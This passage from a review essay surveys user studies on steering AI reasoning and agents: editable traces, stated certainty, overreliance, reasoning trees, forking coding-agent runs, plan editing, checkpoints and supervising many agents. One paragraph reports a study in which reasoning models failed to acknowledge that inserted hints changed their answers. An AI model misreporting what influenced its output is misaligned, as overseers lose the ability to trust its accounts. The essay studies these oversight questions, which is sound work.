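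Both systems let participants change any part of the reasoning, so permission to edit does not explain Hippo's higher control rating. One person said of the baseline, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start." Only four people typed their own experiences or opinions into the baseline text. In Hippo, all 16 answered the system's questions and regenerated or added something. They rarely changed anything else, and one explained that the reasoning already made sense.

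The questions therefore prompted most of the steering, but they also lowered one participant's trust. This person took frequent requests for confirmation as a sign that "the model is not that good".

Hippo's users probably had more actual control too, since they put more of their own information into the context. But the designers did not systematically analyze how the model responded to edits, and they do not claim that feedback made the answers more accurate or more personal. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) does report that hints inserted into the traces of three reasoning models reliably changed their answers across 45,000 samples. The models systematically failed to acknowledge the hints' influence, so asking a model is a poor way to find out whether it used an edit.

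A dummy version of Hippo could separate felt control from actual control by showing every edit on screen but leaving some users' edits out of the model's context. If those users rated their control as highly as the others did, the ratings would mostly reflect the display.

### Confidence without a right answer

Researchers can compare people's confidence with their accuracy, as they do with a model's scores, but only when a question has a right answer. The dilemma about the friend doesn't have one, since one person could reasonably decide to confront the friend and another to say nothing.

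People's confidence rose from 5.06 to 6.06 with Hippo, which has at least two possible explanations. They may have understood the trade-offs better, or an answer that mentioned their own circumstances may have reassured them. The researchers also could not see how the decisions turned out, because the situations were hypothetical.

Seven participants felt more cautious with Hippo, seven felt less cautious and two were neutral. One participant who felt less cautious had spent more time on the reasoning and said, "I trust the final response to align with my feedback." But an answer that follows a user's feedback closely can still be bad advice, especially if the feedback was mistaken.

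Researchers could still test some parts of a dilemma. They could insert a false claim about the legal steps for taking over a parent's finances, for example, and see whether people noticed it and became less confident.

Felder and colleagues asked people to judge answers after reading either a raw trace or one of two ReTrace displays. The questions had right answers but were too easy to leave much room for improvement in calibration. Participants were right in 17 of 18 cases with the raw trace and in 16 and 17 of 18 with the displays, and their confidence was high throughout and almost always justified. Some became more doubtful after seeing the model check itself repeatedly, but most linked their trust to understanding how it had reached the answer.

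### One sentence of certainty

Users can learn how confident a model is from a score or from a sentence in its reasoning. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested how such sentences affected 68 people. Each person saw answers to six factual yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, with step-by-step reasoning. Half of the reasoning texts contained a deliberate flaw. Some texts ended with a sentence such as "I am confident in my reasoning", some with an expression of doubt and some with neither. The researchers added these sentences to both correct and flawed reasoning.

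| | Accepted the answer | Confidence in the decision, out of 7 | Trust in the information, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 94% | 5.77 | 4.09 |
| Flawed reasoning | 86% | 5.47 | 3.81 |
| Sentence of certainty | 96% | 5.96 | 4.14 |
| No such sentence | 91% | 5.59 | 3.97 |
| Sentence of doubt | 84% | 5.31 | 3.75 |

Replacing certainty with doubt lowered acceptance by 12 percentage points, while a flaw in the reasoning lowered it by 8. Participants noticed the quality of the reasoning, but a single sentence expressing certainty or doubt, which carried no information about that quality, had at least as large an effect. It made no significant difference whether the reasoning appeared at once, after a delay or only when the user clicked a button.

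The acceptance rates don't measure overreliance, because a flawed explanation could accompany a right answer. In the paper's example, the model is asked whether Miami is on the West Coast. The flawed explanation places Miami in California, then on the Atlantic, and correctly concludes that it is not on the West Coast. A user would be right to accept this answer and wrong to reject it because the model expressed doubt. In a reasoning tree, the user would need to prune the step about California but keep the conclusion.

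Other experiments found weaker effects of certainty. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their decisions when the AI was more certain, but only by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. The type of explanation made no difference. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched their answers, and that its effect depended on the explanation's quality.

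People are also more likely to adopt an AI's answer when they are less sure of their own. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants solved a problem, rated their confidence and then saw the AI's answer. Those with the lowest confidence adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for those with the highest. Relying on confidence in this way is sensible as long as people know when they are likely to be right.

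### Do people know how well they are doing?

People often don't gain control and well-placed trust, according to *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026). Its preregistered experiment gave 559 people ten logic questions of the kind used for admission to US law schools and required them to consult a chatbot on each one. One group saw only the chatbot's answers, another saw a full reasoning trace and had to press a button to see the answer, and a third saw a summary of the reasoning with the answer. The chatbot was right on only five of the ten questions in every condition.

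| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-20b | GPT-5 |
| Participants | 187 | 183 | 189 |
| Right answers, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Trust in the AI, out of 5 | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |

All three groups greatly overestimated their scores, even though the researchers offered a small bonus for an accurate estimate. People's estimates were almost unrelated to their actual scores. Their confidence on single questions was slightly more informative. A right answer had a higher confidence rating than a wrong one about 56% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

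The full-trace group had the lowest scores and the largest overestimate, but it also used a different model, because GPT-5 provides only summaries. The two models were equally accurate on these questions but may have differed in style and in the kinds of mistakes they made. The two groups that used GPT-5 make a fairer comparison. Between them, seeing a summary raised trust by 0.22 points but did not increase the number of right answers.

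Participants' comments help explain why the traces had so little effect. In the full-trace group, 35% used the model as their main source of answers and 31% followed its reasoning through the problem. Only 21% formed an answer first and then compared it with the model's reasoning, although the button was meant to encourage this. With summaries, 29% did so. Another 10% of the full-trace group found the trace a burden, and some asked the model to shorten it.

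### Can they tell right answers from wrong ones?

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied whether a model's reasoning helps people judge its answer when they cannot easily solve the problem themselves. They gave high school graduates science and mathematics problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

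The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw either the reasoning trace, a summary of it, an argument for the answer that another model had written afterwards, or arguments for and against the answer.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
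| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

People who saw a reasoning trace accepted more of the right answers than people who saw no explanation, but accepted wrong answers at the same rate. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, by about four points. These results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that reasoning traces make people accept answers regardless of whether they are correct.

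Participants who saw arguments for and against an answer accepted wrong answers least often. Of the five conditions, this one most resembles a display of competing branches. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% could easily be due to chance. Overall, participants made correct judgments 60.4% of the time whether they saw the two-sided arguments or the trace.

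People judged answers less accurately when they found the reasoning helpful. When they called a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% of them correctly. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, so confusing reasoning was a useful sign that an answer might be wrong.

The traces seem more useful here than in the experiment with logic questions. This may be because people only had to judge an answer, whereas Fernandes and colleagues asked them to solve each problem. Their study was much larger, so it is better evidence about performance, but they did not report separate rates for how often people followed right and wrong advice.

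### Scores on branches and steps

No published controlled experiment appears to have shown a model's branch scores to some users and hidden them from others. The closest studies examine confidence scores for finished answers. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reviews earlier work, including a study which found that confidence scores affected trust much less than the model's stated or observed accuracy did. Another study found that the scores helped people calibrate their trust but did not by themselves improve the decisions that people and the model made together.

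Branch scores could have a different effect, because they also influence which alternatives people read. A good experiment would give everyone the same tree, with real scores for one group, no scores for another and shuffled scores for a third. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the scores improve people's choices. If people with shuffled scores mostly chose the branch with the highest score, they would be following the scores without checking the reasoning.

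Some systems already rate the quality of individual steps. *Criticality* (Chang, Srinivasan and Palani, 2026) describes a tool for making decisions based on a long report. In its example, a student uses a 290-page report on the job market to choose a career. The tool writes its reasoning one part at a time, starting with the student's goal, then moving to assumptions, a comparison of options and the likely consequences. The student can edit each part before the tool writes the next.

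Users can also switch off individual items, such as an assumption they reject, and the tool leaves them out when it generates the next part. This gives users actual control over what the model receives. The tool searches the report for evidence and, by default, switches off assumptions that the report contradicts or does not support well enough, but users can switch them back on.

Each part of the reasoning has nine icons for qualities such as clarity, logic and fairness. Red marks a major problem, yellow a minor one and green none. When the student's goal gets a red icon for precision, an "auto-fix" button offers a more specific version. The student accepts it, the tool evaluates it again and the icon turns green. A user could easily mistake the green icon for an independent check, even though the same system found the problem, wrote the repair and approved it.

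The comparison of options uses a weighted sum. If s is an option's score on a criterion and w is the weight the user gives that criterion, from 1 to 10, the option's total is

S = Σ w · s.

In an invented example, one career scores 8 for growth and 4 for how quickly the student could learn the skills, while another scores 5 and 8. With a weight of 5 on both criteria, the second career wins by 65 to 60. With a weight of 8 on growth and 2 on learning speed, the first wins by 72 to 56. The sliders let users apply their own priorities, but someone who already prefers the first career can also move them until it wins.

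Thirteen people used Criticality for one decision and ChatGPT 5 Pro for another. Many preferred Criticality, and raters who did not know which system had been used scored the rationales written with it higher, though a well-argued decision can still turn out badly. The two systems differed in many ways, so the study cannot show what the icons contributed. Criticality also writes a summary with a recommendation and reasons, which may have helped people write better rationales.

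### Does steering make people more careful or more confident?

Some evidence suggests that intervening makes people think harder. Hippo's users reported greater awareness of the model's assumptions, and some became more cautious. In *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an AI system helped people find possible flaws in their own arguments about house prices. They over-relied on the AI less often than people with ordinary AI support did, but the task took more mental effort.

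People may not welcome this effort. Before building Criticality, Chang and colleagues asked five professionals what kind of guidance they wanted. Four preferred direct recommendations about what to change, and one preferred questions that prompt reflection. None chose provocations, the challenging comments that *It makes you think* recommends for restoring critical thinking.

Fernandes and colleagues suggest asking users for their own tentative solution while the model is still working. Hiding the answer behind a button had not led most people to form one. A reasoning-tree interface could ask users how they would approach the problem before it shows the first branches. They would then have something to compare the branches with, as the student in iToT's graph proof did.

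The opposite concern is that helping to write the reasoning makes people overconfident in it. The Hippo user who mentioned a friend's gaslighting was excited to see advice about it in the answer. The model wrote that advice after receiving the user's description, but it can look like agreement from an independent source. *Interactive Reasoning* warns that users could steer the model with biased feedback, get a harmful result and end up more confident in it.

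The experiment with logic questions gives this concern some indirect support. Participants who found the interaction more interesting and enjoyable overestimated their scores more. Those who said they had planned and monitored their thinking more carefully also overestimated slightly more. Both findings are correlations, and nobody in that study edited a trace. Still, they are a reason to doubt people's reports that an interface made them think harder.

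None of these studies isolates the effect of helping to write the reasoning. To test it, researchers could pair each person who edits a trace with someone who only reads the edited trace and the resulting answer. Both would judge whether that answer is correct, on a question with a known solution. If editing makes people think harder, editors should reject more wrong answers than readers do. If it makes them overconfident, editors should be surer of their judgments than readers without being right more often.

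## How does steering carry over to agents and very large searches?

A user of a tree like iToT's can read less by expanding only one thought per layer. If the model writes three continuations for every thought, a full tree of four layers contains 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 thoughts, but this user reads only 12, three per layer. At ten seconds per thought, that takes two minutes instead of 20. A fifth layer would add 243 thoughts to the full tree but only three to the user's reading.

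The first choice hides most of the 108 unread thoughts. Each thought in the first layer has 39 others below it, so passing over two of them hides 78. The second choice hides 24, the third hides six and the last hides none. The user therefore skips the most thoughts when they know least about where each branch leads. Leaving a branch unexpanded saves computation, but the user won't find any good answer there unless they go back.

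As a compromise, the user can expand two thoughts per layer, which means reading 21 thoughts (3 + 6 + 6 + 6). Suppose only one path leads to the answer and the user recognizes the right thought 80% of the time at each layer. If they kept one thought per layer, they would stay on the path through all four layers 41% of the time. If keeping two raised the chance at each layer to 95%, they would succeed 81% of the time but have to read nine more thoughts.

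### Deciding what to read first

An interface can also help the user decide where to look. Hippo stops only at nodes it has flagged for feedback, and iToT stacks thoughts that have the same meaning. Conklin and North propose four levels of detail for long conversations: an overview of the whole conversation, a summary of each exchange, groups of reasoning steps, and the original text. Two groups stay linked if any step in one links to a step in the other, and the display keeps the type and number of those links. Opening a group shows its individual steps again.

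Summaries can hide problems that the user needs to see. Suppose one step in a travel plan sets a budget of $600 and another recommends a cruise that costs $900. A summary such as "a Caribbean cruise within the budget" reads well but leaves out the contradiction. Conklin and North therefore want each summary to list unresolved disagreements and the number of steps it replaces.

They also suggest a rule for ordering the steps that a user should inspect:

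S(v) = U(v) × D(v).

U(v) measures how uncertain step v is, and D(v) is the weighted importance of the conclusions that depend on v. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Step in a travel plan | Uncertainty, U | Consequences, D | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| The budget is $600 | 0.3 | 10 | 3.0 |
| The trip starts on March 14 | 0.1 | 12 | 1.2 |
| One beach is quieter than another | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |

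Sorting by the product of uncertainty and consequences puts the budget first. Uncertainty alone would put the beach first, although little depends on it, and sorting only by consequences would put the date first, although it is probably right.

Both measurements behind the result are unreliable. If U comes from the model's stated confidence, a confident mistake like those in Theron's experiment gets a value near zero and drops to the bottom of the list, however much depends on it. D depends on the links between steps, which software often gets wrong. If the software found only three of the budget's ten consequences, the budget's score would fall from 3.0 to 0.9, the same as the beach's.

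Conklin and North call the rule a design hypothesis and have not yet reported a test of it. They plan to compare it with sorting by uncertainty alone and by consequences alone. Their design would always show serious contradictions and any assumptions the user has marked, regardless of score, and would let the user open any step, even one with a low score.

### Forking an agent's run

An agent is a language model that can act through other software, for instance by editing files, running commands or using websites. A branch of its work is a series of actions and their results. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes VibeTrace, which draws this series for the open-source coding agent OpenCode and lets the user restart from an earlier action.

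Yan and colleagues first interviewed 12 people who regularly used coding agents. When an agent went wrong, they could let it continue and risk more errors, or restart it and lose the good work it had already done. They also distrusted the agents' summaries, which described actions without evidence that the agent had taken them. VibeTrace therefore records each of the agent's actions with its output and the resulting state. This record is available even when a provider hides the model's reasoning.

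The display shows each action as a node. Larger nodes represent actions that took longer, opacity shows how many tokens an action used, and failed actions are red. To redirect the agent, the user picks an earlier node and types a new instruction. The agent keeps the history up to that point and continues on a new branch, while the old branch stays visible for comparison.

One user asked an agent for a web application that suggests meals. The agent built it in a visual style he disliked, without asking him first. He wanted to keep their earlier discussion of the features, so he forked the run just before the agent started building and told it to settle the design with him first. The agent then asked several questions about style, and he preferred the new version.

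In a controlled study, 20 people who had used coding agents answered ten multiple-choice questions about recorded runs, five with VibeTrace and five with OpenCode's normal text display. The questions asked what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. People answered 95% correctly in an average of 44.0 seconds with VibeTrace, compared with 76% in 99.7 seconds with the text display.

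This is good evidence that the display helps people read a run, although Yan and colleagues wrote the questions for their own system. The participants did not fork anything, so the study does not show whether redirecting an agent leads to better work. Eight experts used the full system on two programming tasks and rated its usability 85.9 out of 100, but that test had no comparison group.

VibeTrace can turn a successful correction into a written instruction for later tasks, called a skill. After the meal application, it stored a skill to agree on the visual design before building. In a benchmark test, skills raised the share of software problems solved from 65.0% to 68.0% and cut costs by 15.5%. With 20 test problems, this is a rise from 13.0 to 13.6 solved per run. A program, not a person, gave the feedback. It checked each answer with the benchmark's tests and, if the answer was wrong,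 forked the run with a standard hint to look harder for the cause.

### Editing the plan and supervising the work

People can also steer an agent by correcting its plan before it acts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent based on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The agent wrote a plan for an everyday task, then carried it out in a simulation, turning each main step into one action.

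The researchers assigned people to four groups. The first could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. The second could supervise the execution by approving each action, commenting on it or specifying a different one. The third could do both, and the fourth could do neither. The table shows how often the task ended with the correct result.

| Task | Original plan | Neither | Supervise only | Edit plan only | Both |
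|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | flawed | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| TV repair appointment | flawed | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarms | correct | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Return flight | correct | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | correct | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Involving people made no significant difference on average, but it helped in some cases and hurt in others. In a currency task, the plan put two exchanges into one step, so the agent carried out only one of them. Splitting the step fixed this, but few people managed to do it. Across all tasks, people used the delete button 394 times and the split button 126 times. People supervising the currency task couldn't fix it during execution because they could no longer add steps.

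The plan for the trip to Japan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Supervisors could catch this, and accuracy rose from 6% to 23%. For the alarms, both the plan and the execution were usually right, but letting people edit the plan significantly lowered accuracy. The Vis-CoT and Deep Interaction experiments did not measure this kind of damage.

About a third of the tasks failed even when the plan had the top quality rating. In nearly half of those failures, the agent filled in a wrong detail, such as a date or an amount, and in most of the others it failed to produce a valid action. Checking the plan cannot catch these mistakes because the agent makes them while carrying it out.

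Taking part also did not improve people's judgment of the plans. Participants in all four groups judged about half of them correctly. Most trusted the flawed plans, which were well organized and covered most of the request. But the measure is somewhat strict. It counts trust in the credit card plan as a mistake, even though the agent completed that task correctly 78% of the time without help.

People found the work more demanding and were less confident about the stage they had handled. He and colleagues report that one participant would have preferred to plan, test, observe the result and return to the plan. The researchers suggest showing the action each step would produce while the user is still editing, which would have made the missing currency exchange visible. Current agents are far more capable than GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the success rates are out of date.

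### Why going back may not undo an action

Deleting a thought only removes text from the context, but an action's effects remain after its record is deleted. If an agent has booked a flight and is then forked from a point before the booking, its history no longer includes the booking, but the ticket still exists. The agent could then book a second one.

Some actions, such as editing a text file, are easy to reverse because the software has saved the earlier state. Others need a new action to cancel them, which may cost money or fail. An agent cannot take back an email that someone has read or a password it has sent to a stranger. Forking an agent's run from an earlier point therefore works only to the extent that the software can restore the agent's surroundings at that point.

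Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, saves a checkpoint before each user message. The user can go back to a checkpoint and restore the conversation, the files or both. Even within one computer, this is limited because Claude Code keeps file snapshots for only the 100 most recent checkpoints.

| Change since the checkpoint | Does rewinding undo it? |
|---|---|
| Claude edited a file with its editing tools | yes, in most cases |
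| Claude changed a file by running a shell command | no |
| A helper agent edited a file | usually not |
| The user or another session edited a file | usually not |
| Claude edited a file through a symbolic or hard link | no, the program skips it and shows a warning |

A user can also choose whether to restore the conversation, the files or both. Restoring only the conversation leaves edits on the disk that are no longer in the model's context, while restoring only the files leaves a record in the context of edits that are gone. Either can be useful, but to return completely to an earlier point, a user has to restore both and check for changes that the program did not track. Anthropic recommends Git, a standard system for storing versions of code, for anything permanent.

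When an action can't be undone, the user has to step in beforehand. A review is worth the interruption if

p · c · L > r,

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, c is the chance that the user would notice, L is the loss and r is the cost of the user's attention. Suppose a booking has a 2% chance of being wrong, the user would catch half of such errors, and a wrong ticket costs $300. The review then saves $3 on average, which may justify half a minute. If the airline allowed free cancellation, the same review would save almost nothing. A rule for ordering an agent's steps by their consequences would need to take this into account, since two equally uncertain actions can differ greatly in how hard they are to reverse.

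A failed action may also have no consequences. One VibeTrace user inspected a run in which three actions had turned red. The first was a web search that had hit a usage limit, but later searches worked. The other two failures had stopped the agent from saving its report, because it didn't have permission to write files. The user could find the failures by their color, but he had to read further to learn which ones mattered.

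### What current products offer

By late 2026, widely used assistants and coding agents let people branch, rewind, plan and redirect. Most of these features work on the user's conversation or on the agent's run as a whole. Unlike iToT, they do not prompt the model for several competing next steps and rank them.

The simplest way to steer is to branch the conversation. BGR's *ChatGPT Just Got A Useful New Feature No Other Chatbot Can Match* describes a menu option that copies a ChatGPT conversation up to a chosen reply into a new chat, where the user can take it in a different direction. According to OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI*, the "/fork" command in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, does the same for a coding session and keeps the original. Claude Code has a similar command, "/branch".

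Two coding branches can still interfere with each other if they change the same files. OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan* lists a feature that keeps tasks in separate Git worktrees (parallel working copies of a project), so each branch has its own files as well as its own conversation.

Rewinding in Claude Code is coarser than forking in VibeTrace because the user can return to any of their own messages but not to an action in the middle of the agent's work. If the agent took 50 actions after one message and only the 40th was wrong, rewinding the files and the conversation would discard the first 39 too.

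Codex has a "/plan" command that asks for a proposal before the work starts. In Claude Code's plan mode, Claude studies the code and presents a plan, and it cannot edit files until the engineer approves that plan. Anthropic writes in its training material that at this stage "changing course is still a matter of editing a document". This protects the files while the user thinks, but the results of *Plan-Then-Execute* suggest that many people will approve a plan that merely looks sensible.

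Users can also redirect a run. In 2025, TechRadar's *You can now interrupt ChatGPT as it learns to take feedback* reported that ChatGPT users could click "Update" to add information while the model was still preparing an answer. OpenAI's *Codex-maxxing for long-running work* defines steering as adding the next instruction while Codex is already working. One of its examples is "Show me the preview link before anything is posted", which adds a check before an action that would be hard to undo.

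The timing of such a message matters. GitHub's software kit for its Copilot agent lets developers insert a message into the agent's current turn, which suits a correction, or queue it for the next turn, which suits a further task. OpenAI warns that with GPT-6 models, a message like "don't send it" may arrive too late to cancel a tool that has already started. Even a timely message may not change the answer, as happened in the SteerSearch tests.

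For longer jobs, OpenAI lets Codex users set a goal that stays active until the agent finishes, pauses or needs more input. The app shows the agent's progress, and the user can pause the work or rewrite the goal. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex* explains that ChatGPT's Work mode, an agent for research and documents, also lets users redirect the agent and approve important actions. Users who speak to it on the web or a phone still have to approve those actions on the screen.

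Frequent approval requests also use up attention, and people may start to approve them without checking. Codex therefore offers an automatic reviewer for some of the actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. Codex continues if the reviewer approves an action, and if not, it may try something safer or ask the user. The user is interrupted less often but no longer sees the actions the reviewer approves, including any it approves by mistake.

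### Directing hundreds of agents

Agents can also create branches for one another. In Codex, agents can open, read and fork other tasks, while the user follows them in a separate view. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe a version of GPT-6 Pro in which several agents work on different parts of a task at once. Users can watch the agents' progress and open completed tasks to see what each agent did.

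This works for a handful of agents. With 1,000 runs, answering a single question about each at the VibeTrace participants' pace of 44 seconds would take more than 12 hours. Better displays reduce the time per run, but a person still falls behind when the search adds runs faster than they can read them. People then have to work mainly on the search's inputs and outputs. They can set the goal, the limits on what agents may do, the criteria for a good result and when to stop.

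In Google DeepMind's tournament of research ideas, agents compare the ideas and a scientist reviews the final proposal. Even 100 ideas can form 4,950 pairs, so it makes sense to leave the comparisons to software. A scientist who reads only the final proposal never sees the ideas that lost, so the scientist's influence on those ideas depends on the criteria for the comparisons.

Those criteria have to be stricter as the search grows. Suppose 1,000 agents each submit a solution, and five are right. A checker that passes 90% of right solutions and 1% of wrong ones would pass four or five right solutions and about ten wrong ones. Most of the solutions that reached the user would be wrong, even though the checker is very accurate. If it passed only 0.1% of wrong solutions, about four in five of those that reached the user would be right.

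Reading a random sample of runs is better for finding common faults than rare good ideas. If 5% of the runs share a fault, such as misreading the same instruction, a person who reads 50 runs has a 92% chance of seeing it at least once. They could then correct the instruction for every agent. But if one run in 1,000 contains the only good idea, a sample of 50 has a 5% chance of including it.

One correction can also affect many branches at once, as corrected scores do in VIDEE, or carry over to later tasks, as skills do in VibeTrace. This multiplies the effects of a few minutes of human attention, including the effects of any mistakes. For example, someone who once wanted to discuss colors before building a website might not want every later agent to stop and ask.

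To prevent this, VibeTrace has a language model rate whether each correction is reusable, informative and safe before anything is stored. It also records which run and which feedback a skill came from, so the user can trace an unwanted habit to its source. The benchmark test did not compare the model's ratings with people's judgments of which corrections should carry over.

The goal deserves the most careful reading, because every agent works from it. If it misses what the user wants to know, as the trivially true statement in the kinetic theory proof did, inspecting more branches will not fix it. Checking the goal beforehand takes the same few minutes for 10,000 agents as for ten.
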